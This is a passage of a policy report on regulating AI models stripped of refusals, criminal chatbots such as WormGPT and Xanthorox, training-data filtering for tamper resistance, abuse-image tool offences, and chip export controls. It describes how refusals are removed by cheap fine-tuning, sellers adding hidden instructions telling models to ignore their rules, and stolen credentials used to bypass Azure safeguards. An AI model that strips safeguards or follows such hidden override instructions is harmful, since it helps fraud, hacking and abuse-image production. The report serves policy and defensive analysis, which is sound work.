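A compute threshold can't single out people who remove a model's refusals, so lawmakers would have to ban the removal itself. Such a ban would be almost impossible to enforce against people working at home, and it would also prohibit legitimate work. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals, and a researcher at NCITE said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

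A ban on publishing altered models would be easier to enforce because publication leaves a public trace, but it would still involve many people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published altered models, 61% of which had published only one. Many of the accounts may belong to people who live abroad or use false names. Businesses are easier to find. One company commissioned an altered model for its paid service, and other people then repackaged that model 73 times.

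Such a ban should apply only to models that would be dangerous if they stopped refusing harmful requests. Many altered models are small, and one that writes explicit fiction is a different problem from one that could help someone grow a pathogen. The law would also need to let researchers share dangerous versions with one another, so that the people who test safeguards can check each other's work.

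### Duties on sites and cloud providers

There are few hosting sites, and their owners are known. Much of what they host also comes from a few uploaders. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its 936 altered models, but copies made by other people remain. Taking down an original model has even less effect, because each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies.

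The law could require sites to remove dangerous models when officials report them, look for new copies, and restrict some downloads to people who have proved their identity. Removing whole accounts would also take down many other models. One of the three large accounts has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were altered versions. Uploaders could also stop labelling their models as altered, and the site would have to test them. A rule for Hugging Face alone would miss other sites. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models, 43% mentioned one other registry, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

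A site that runs models for its users can do much more than one that only stores files, because it receives the requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports on popular applications on Hugging Face and some that the investigators set up there themselves. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It would be reasonable to require the operator of such a service to filter requests much as a chatbot company does.

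Cloud providers matter mainly for the largest models. Hadley gives the example of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which nobody could run on a home computer. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $70 an hour, or about $50,000 a month, and the provider could identify the customer. Hadley wants providers to check customers who run stripped models on a large scale. But a model with 8 billion parameters needs only 8 gigabytes and runs on many laptops. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found, and people can use them without a cloud provider.

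### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Refusals added in post-training leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it. They filtered the training data to remove biology text that might be relevant to weapons, using a list of keywords, followed in one version by an automatic classifier. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

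The filtered models did much worse on harmless biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the filter's effect, so a hospital fine-tuning a model would be unlikely to undo it by accident.

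Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous text that a user put in the prompt or a search tool found. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no version withstood retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general behaviour such as producing abusive text. If so, hacking skills may be hard to filter out, because they draw on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful. Their models were also small. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by a standard estimate (six operations per parameter per token), roughly 4,400 times less than the 10^26 threshold.

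O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to undo the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. The data may be the larger obstacle, since the dataset and test questions used in the experiment cost over $200,000 to make. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Retraining restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the missing data are easy to obtain.

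Other researchers have tried to strengthen the method, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents, the difference was about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training against the unwanted text at regular intervals. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times more retraining than with filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or a ten-thousandth of the amount in the original training.

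Researchers disagree about why filtering works. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing knowledge explains the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. They argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

A regulator could still reasonably require developers to filter information about biological weapons out of training data, because filtering costs them little and would stop people who have neither the data nor the skill to retrain a model. But the regulator should not approve the release of a dangerous model's weights just because its training data was filtered. Independent testers should first try to restore the missing knowledge, with a budget that a serious attacker might have.

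### How the EU, the United States and China treat open weights

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but under Article 53 this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties to assess and reduce risk as one that keeps its weights private.

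American bills vary more in how they treat open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover developers that only publish weights. The July FRONTIER text would cover developers regardless of how they release their models, so a large company that published its weights would have the same duties as one that kept them private. However, an emergency order would not bind outsiders who already had copies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is the right time to review an open-weight model, provided officials assessed it with its refusals removed.

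China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3's weights would presumably be exempt, while a later model might need a licence before its developer could publish it abroad. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, though it could also use the licences to protect Chinese companies' technology.

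Beijing's choice matters to regulators elsewhere because people alter Chinese models about as often as Western ones. In 10a Labs' data, the Chinese share of new entries rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. An American rule on publishing weights would directly cover only about half of the models people alter.

### The case for and against open release

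Much of the research on safeguards depends on open weights. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the results of O'Brien and colleagues because they could download the same models and run their own experiments. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to ask the developer for access.

Open weights also let a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers, and let a small company build a product without paying one of the five leading laboratories or asking its permission. Countries that will never train a frontier model can run one under their own laws. People who run their own copy of a model can't lose it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. Hadley warns about terrorism, but for these reasons he still regards open models as among the most valuable developments in the field.

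Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one tool for removing safeguards, makes a more radical argument. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what AI may say, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. The worry about concentration is serious, but it supports publishing capable models more strongly than removing every refusal, since a small company can compete with a model that won't help make a nerve agent.

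Opponents of open release can point out that the same independence protects terrorists, who have no account to lose and no provider watching them. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. He does not say how many involved altered models, and NPR found mostly anecdotes about how people use such models. Evidence of harm from altered models is therefore limited so far, but it comes from weaker models than developers will publish next year. If one of those gave real help with a pandemic pathogen, no licence, fine or order could undo its release.

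The weak evidence is a good reason to leave most open models alone, but officials also have good reason to hold back the few that fail a demanding test, because nobody can undo a release. The leading closed developers would profit from a broad restriction on open weights, so officials should publish their reasons for each refusal and review it every few months. Holding back a model protects almost nobody once people can download an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

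## Criminals who build or sell AI

Some people alter downloaded models and sell them to fraudsters, hackers or people who want abusive images. Others sell disguised access to a lawful company's chatbot. Very few of these sellers, if any, have trained their own model. This makes them easier to disrupt, because a criminal product often stops working when a lawful company withdraws its service.

### The market since WormGPT

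WormGPT, the first well-known chatbot made for criminals, went on sale in 2023. WormGPT's maker reportedly started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware data, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The journalist Brian Krebs identified the maker, and the service closed that summer. The maker blamed the closure on bad publicity.

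Other sellers soon took over the name because buyers recognised it. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, found that the current versions share no code with the original. One of them, which Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. A rival, Xanthorox, cost $300 a month, while KawaiiGPT was free.

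By June 2026, the criminal AI market had subscriptions and customer support like those of ordinary software companies, but many products were short-lived or fraudulent. Rapid7 found that buyers mostly wanted help with routine work, such as writing phishing emails, translating messages to victims and sorting stolen data. Criminals at the cheap end of the market usually relied on free tools or stolen accounts at lawful AI companies.

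Other criminals sell image generators. A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell them to other offenders at a significant profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on how hard the charity looks, but the rise in videos is too large to be explained by more searching alone.

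### What the products run on

Security firms have analyzed several of these products. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no models that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own machines. The seller of Xanthorox claimed to have one, but the researchers' technical analysis indicated that it was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, with requests routed to hide their destination.

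Another firm, Cato Networks, examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name on BreachForums, a criminal forum. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one was a wrapper around xAI's Grok and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the seller had added hidden instructions for the model to ignore its own rules. Rapid7 assessed a wider range of products, mainly from their advertising, prices and known history, and concluded that most were wrappers or altered open-weight models.

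All these firms sell protection against cyberattacks, so they benefit when criminals seem formidable. That makes this finding more credible, because a market in resold chatbots is less frightening than a secret criminal laboratory. A bigger problem is that the firms can examine only what is for sale, and a gang that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it.

Academic studies support this. *Malla* (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and searched them with 145 keywords related to language models. The researchers then used hosting pages and download links to trace some products to their source, linking FreedomGPT, for example, to an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped how open models descend from one another through fine-tuning,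 merging and compression. It found altered models inside hundreds of malicious applications, and forum users sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for the paid criminal chatbots.

Forum conversations suggest that enthusiasm for these products exceeds their use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found long threads speculating about AI crime and many requests for free access. The chats with the tools that users pasted into the forums were mostly very general.

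In July 2026, Meredith Burkart of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that underground markets also sell homegrown models (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). The article gives no example, and "homegrown" could mean fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. Unit 42 described both WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as purpose-built, but WormGPT 4's makers would not disclose what it runs on, and Ciancaglini and Sancho found that KawaiiGPT relies on commercial models such as DeepSeek and Gemini. A criminal model trained from scratch may exist, but none of these studies has confirmed one.

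### Why a gang alters a model instead of training one

If every subscriber to WormGPT 4's channel had bought permanent access, the seller would have earned about $126,000, though most subscribers probably bought nothing. The $160 million training run from the earlier example would cost more than 1,200 times that amount, while training an existing model to stop refusing requests can cost less than $200.

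A gang could afford to train a small model. GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost about $23,000 at today's chip prices. But much better models are free to download, so nobody would pay for one like this, and that deters criminals more than the cost of training does.

For the same reason, cheaper training alone will not produce criminal AI laboratories. At the tenfold yearly gain from better methods discussed earlier, the $160 million model would cost about $62,000 to train after three years. The seller of a successful chatbot could pay that, but newer open-weight models would probably outperform it by then.

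A gang would have more reason to train its own model if it needed something that no available model could be made to do. This could happen if leading developers stopped publishing weights, or filtered out knowledge that criminals wanted and could supply themselves. Offenders who make abuse images already have data that lawful developers exclude, but they add it to an existing model because that is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A large ransomware group might be able to afford to train its own model, but it would probably find it easier to steal one.

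In the nearer term, sellers may stop depending on commercial services. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel told Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models require technical skill and a lot of computing power. As open models improve and become easier to run, sellers can move to ones that no company can switch off. That would hurt enforcement more than a few gangs training their own models would.

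### From an advertisement to an arrest

Sellers have to advertise, so police can find offers fairly easily by searching forums and Telegram channels, much as *Malla* did. But an advertisement proves little about the product. DevilGPT, despite its name, mainly collects links to other AI tools. Investigators usually need to buy access and test it. Testing may also reveal the underlying model, and therefore which company, if any, can shut the product down.

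Identifying sellers takes longer because most use false names and the people involved may live in several countries. Investigators can look for a reused nickname, an old email address or a payment that leads to a bank account. A journalist identified the seller of the original WormGPT before investigators did.

The authorities can sometimes act before they have identified a seller. If the product depends on a hosted model, the model's provider can revoke the API key, the credential that lets the seller's software send requests. Ciancaglini and Sancho call this a kill switch for malware that uses a commercial model to write its code. Malware could avoid it by carrying its own model, but a download of more than ten gigabytes onto a victim's computer is easy to notice. A chatbot seller can get around a revoked key more easily by opening another account or buying a stolen one, which Vitaly Simonovich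 of Cato called a cat-and-mouse game. If the seller runs a downloaded copy of Mixtral, there is no key to revoke.

Card companies can also help with enforcement, since they can stop processing a seller's subscriptions without knowing how the model works. Sellers who take cryptocurrency avoid card companies, but most eventually want ordinary money, and an exchange that checks its customers' identities may then know who they are. Hosting companies can remove the website, though a seller with loyal customers can announce a new address within hours.

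Police can seize servers and web domains with a court order. The customer records may be more useful than the software, since they can lead police to people who used it for fraud or abuse. A seizure rarely ends the trade. Police have repeatedly taken down versions of BreachForums, for example, and criminals have revived it each time.

Prosecutors then need an offence that covers making or selling the tool. Since 2008, Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. A seller could claim, sometimes truthfully, to have built the product for security testing. WhiteRabbitNeo, a model for lawful security testers, is also in demand on criminal forums. An advertisement promising easy money from phishing would make the seller's claim much harder to believe.

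### What the cases have achieved

Microsoft brought a civil case against a network it calls Storm-2139. The members used stolen customer credentials to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed its safeguards and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users.

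In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that their network depended on. Members began to blame one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two members in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

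Microsoft's lawsuit disrupted a service and exposed some of the people behind it within about two months. A criminal case would probably have taken much longer. Civil claimants can sue before they know who the defendants are, and need only show that their case is more likely than not to be true. But Microsoft could not arrest anyone, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in Iran. Microsoft also had a claim, and records of what the network had done, because the network had broken into Microsoft's service. It would have had no claim and no such records against a gang running Mixtral on rented machines.

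Public authorities have used civil law too. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudification websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. One operator, Briver, settled in 2025, paid $100,000 and agreed to stop running such sites. The suit worked against Briver partly because it was a registered company.

Criminal courts have given much heavier sentences, but mainly for what people did with AI. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years. He had used AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, sold some of them, and encouraged other men to rape children. Making the images and encouraging rape would have been crimes whatever software he used.

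### Bans on a kind of tool

Until recently, British police who found a model fine-tuned to make child abuse images could prosecute its owner for the images but not for the model. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), creates offences covering the tools themselves. The EU has added a similar ban to its AI Act.

| | EU ban | UK offence: fake intimate images | UK offence: child abuse images |
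|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since 2 December 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | Still not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Acts covered | Putting a system on the market or into service; using one for this purpose | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | The same acts, and possession |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Three years in prison | Five years in prison |

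The EU's ban covers AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two ways a provider's system can fall under the ban. The first is that the system is intended to produce such material. The second is that such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

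Nudification apps fail the first test. The second test requires ordinary image generators to be designed safely. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as one safeguard that would help a provider meet this requirement. The need for such a rule was clear in January 2026, when the Commission opened an investigation under a different law into X, whose Grok tool had been linked to sexualised images on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

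It is less clear how the second test applies to open-weight models. If someone can strip a model's safeguards in a few minutes with free software, a regulator might argue that doing so is not a significant modification and that the developer should have foreseen it. The developer could reply that a change to the weights is significant however little effort it takes. The Commission or a court will have to settle this, and the outcome could determine whether companies keep publishing capable image models in Europe.

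The fines are better suited to lawful companies than to criminals. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in the table, not the higher. If a seller with sales of €1 million a year counts as a small business, it can be fined no more than €70,000, which is less than a month's sales. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €700 million. National criminal law will therefore have to deter small sellers.

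Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets prison sentences for making or supplying some AI tools, including those for creating fake intimate images. For these image tools, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would consider the tool made or supplied for that use. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used to create such images without consent. Managers who agreed to a company's offence are also guilty. The law applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but not to foreigners who build such tools in other countries.

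The offence on child abuse images is stricter because it includes possession. Someone who received a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce such images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. The offence still had no start date when the legislation website updated its copy of the Act on 25 August.

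Only the British offences outlaw building a tool. The EU's ban starts when someone markets a system, puts it into service or uses it. A law against building lets police act before the tool has produced an image, and one arrest may cut off many users. Such a law works best for tools with a single, recognisable purpose. A model trained on abuse images has no innocent use outside testing and police work, but a model that can write a convincing phishing email can also write an honest letter from a bank. A ban on models that can write such emails would cover nearly every chatbot, so for fraud and hacking, lawmakers have to rely on the seller's intent.

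It is too early to tell how well either system works. The EU's ban is only days old, and the Home Office did not publish its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October, three and a half months after the UK offence took effect.

### Licences and the duties of lawful firms

A licensing system would hardly affect the people who sell these products, because they would not apply for licences and most proposals would exempt such small amounts of fine-tuning anyway. A licence requirement covering every modification could still help prosecutors, since it is easier to prove that someone had no licence than to prove what they intended. But it would also make thousands of hobbyists offenders, which is a lot of harm to accept for simpler trials.

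Duties on the companies that criminals depend on are more promising. The law could require providers of hosted models to check the identity of customers who resell access, look for hidden instructions to break the model's rules, and tell police which accounts they have closed. There is some evidence that such efforts work. *Vibercrime* found widespread frustration on the forums after late 2024, because jailbreaks had become harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Users considered DeepSeek's safeguards weaker, so a duty covering only American companies would send some of them to DeepSeek.

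Stolen accounts need a separate rule, because checking a customer's identity does not help when the real customer is the victim. The rule could require providers to watch for sudden changes in how an account uses a model, suspend the account's API key and warn its owner. The owner may be a hospital or a software company whose service depends on the key, so the provider should be able to block the suspicious requests first and replace the key quickly.

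Under British law, a hosting company is not guilty of the tool offences if it did not know what it was storing and promptly removes the tool once it finds out. A company that ignores a precise report from the police or the IWF is therefore at legal risk. For intimate images themselves, the Act sets a 48-hour deadline for removal, and people who fail to comply can be held personally criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Compliance with a similar deadline for reported tools would be easy to check.

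The law could require payment firms to drop sellers whom the police or a court had identified, and to pass on what they know about them. This would matter most for products built on downloaded models. When a seller runs an altered model on a home computer, no AI provider can report the abuse, but the seller still has to find customers and collect their money.

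## Reaching secret and foreign developers through chips and agreements

Regulators have little direct power over governments and companies that train models in secret, or over developers in other countries. A secret developer needs no customers, so it doesn't have to advertise or collect payments as the seller of a criminal chatbot does. A foreign developer may be obeying every law that applies to it. But they all need thousands of specialised chips to train a large model, and very few companies can supply them.

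### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Training a model takes data, methods and computing. Data and methods are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives three reasons for basing checks on computing, beyond those that led lawmakers to use compute thresholds: frontier developers' sites are large enough to notice, suppliers can withhold chips, and few companies control the supply.

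The last reason is the most important for enforcement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the manufacturing equipment (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). This supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international control list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

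The five leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI suggests that the rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos, generate images or help biologists. A regulator that watched only the five leaders would miss most of the chips someone could use to train a model in secret.

### What a secret training run would need

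The earlier cost formula also shows how long a run takes. At the same chip speed and 35% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform about 1.25 × 10^22 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 334 days. The site would draw roughly 14 megawatts, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. OpenAI's data centres have 1.9 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Many of their chips are newer and do more work per watt, so the 1.4-kilowatt estimate is about right.

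| Chips | FLOP in 334 days | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^24 | 0.14 MW | A tenth of the EU threshold |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | 1.4 MW | EU threshold |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 14 MW | Threshold in California and the FRONTIER bill |
| 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 350 MW | Largest run of mid-2026, if the trend held |

The 350-megawatt site would need its own substation and a very large building, and the researchers who track data centres by satellite would probably find it during construction. In contrast, 100 chips would fit in an ordinary server room. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a small factory, so officials would be unlikely to find it without a tip or a record of who bought the chips.

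Officials might not detect the 14-megawatt project. It would use as much electricity as about 12,000 American homes, so it would need a contract with a power company and a lot of cooling equipment. But many ordinary data centres are that size, so officials could learn that the building existed without learning what its chips were computing. Better signs would be a large chip order from a company with no known customers, a group of AI researchers who had stopped publishing, or an employee who came forward.

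Comparing the number of chips sold with the number in known data centres would not expose a project of this size. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The difference of 4 to 8 million, mostly chips not yet installed, is 400 to 800 times the size of the secret project.

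A large developer could hide a run more easily than a newcomer because it already has the chips. Ten thousand chips are about 0.6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and an unreported run on them would not be noticeable in satellite images or power company records. Finding it would require the internal records and evaluators described earlier. A government could hide a run at a military site, where only another country's intelligence services would be likely to discover it.

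With 10,000 chips, a secret developer would need about 23 years to match the largest training run of mid-2026. It could still build a model that lacked safeguards and matched those the leading developers had built somewhat earlier. To overtake them, it would need stolen model weights or far more chips.

### Registers, customer checks and location checks

A register would record who owns each advanced chip. Belfield proposes first giving every chip a unique identity, then recording each transfer and auditing chips at random. A small audit can be enough for a single data centre. If a centre has registered 10,000 chips and 500 of them are no longer there, inspectors who check 60 serial numbers at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Auditing a worldwide register is harder. If 10,000 chips had disappeared from a register of 20 million, inspectors would need about 6,000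 checks for the same chance, and the missing chip they found might have been discarded because it broke.

For developers that rent chips from a cloud provider, the UN advisers describe a system in which the developer notifies its government, or an international body, before a large training run, and the provider confirms the notification before supplying the computing power. They compare this to the identity checks that airlines and banks already carry out. A customer who wants $160 million of computing power is easy to notice, and the rule would not affect small businesses. Officials would have to add up a customer's orders across providers, because each provider sees only the orders it receives. The advisers also warn that developers can rent from data centres in countries that have not joined the system.

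Timing a chip's replies could help to prove where it is. A trusted server would send the chip a message, the chip would sign a reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This method can distinguish Texas from Shanghai, but not one country from its neighbour. It also does not reveal who is using the chip, and that person may be on another continent.

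Belfield describes a related check on whether a chip is busy. Auditors would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was working on an unreported run. Companies should be more willing to accept this check because the auditors would learn nothing about the content of the work.

The strongest measure would be to sell new chips only to developers that accept oversight, as Belfield also proposes. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so losing access to new chips for one year would leave it with about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. That would hurt more than most of the fines discussed earlier. The threat is weaker against a developer that is content with its present chips, since they keep working for years. Restricting sales would also give a few suppliers, and the governments over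 them, great power over who may compete, so it would need the same published criteria and appeals as a fair licensing system.

### How American export controls work

The United States restricts chip exports mainly to limit the computing power available to China, whatever safeguards Chinese developers use. Although these controls were not designed to make developers build safer models, they are the best available evidence of how well a government can control chips.

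American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. According to Khawam, exporters must attest that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, and total shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its American sales. That limit would still allow nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security objected that officials would struggle to verify the attestations once the chips were in China.

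Until November, Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy restricted chips could also rent access to them in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export law did not cover cloud computing.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) described its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

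- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
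- Advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for companies whose headquarters are in the United States.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the numbers it works with. The chip in the cost formula performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 15,824 and the limit is about 760 such chips. At 35% utilisation, they would take about 440 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and 12 years to perform 10^26. A Chinese developer that stayed within the limit could train a useful model but could not keep up with the frontier, so the limit seems well chosen for its purpose.

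The rule depends on what the exporter knows, but a data centre's customers can change after the sale. BIS tried to address this by also covering later changes of use. It is too early to judge the results, but suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

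The same rule formally cancelled a January 2025 scheme that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. Officials still have other export powers, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, but the standing rules now focus on chips.

### What the Nvidia hearings revealed

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that, after 11 hours of questions, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026,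 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Neither admission proves anything about Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings by 1 December, and noted that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. Still, the dates show that at least five months passed between the start of the inquiry and the end of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia says it never received the formal letter that BIS uses to tell a company it needs a licence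 for a particular customer.

Huang could not tell the committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which is critical of him, and a chief executive need not know such figures by heart. But regulators should not have to ask him. With a register, they could have looked up how many chips Megaspeed owned and sent someone to count them.

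Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China are rough. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, which would be about 1.1 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip market and shares much of its evidence only with subscribers. Part of the public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. But China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would be enough chips for eleven projects with 10,000 chips each.

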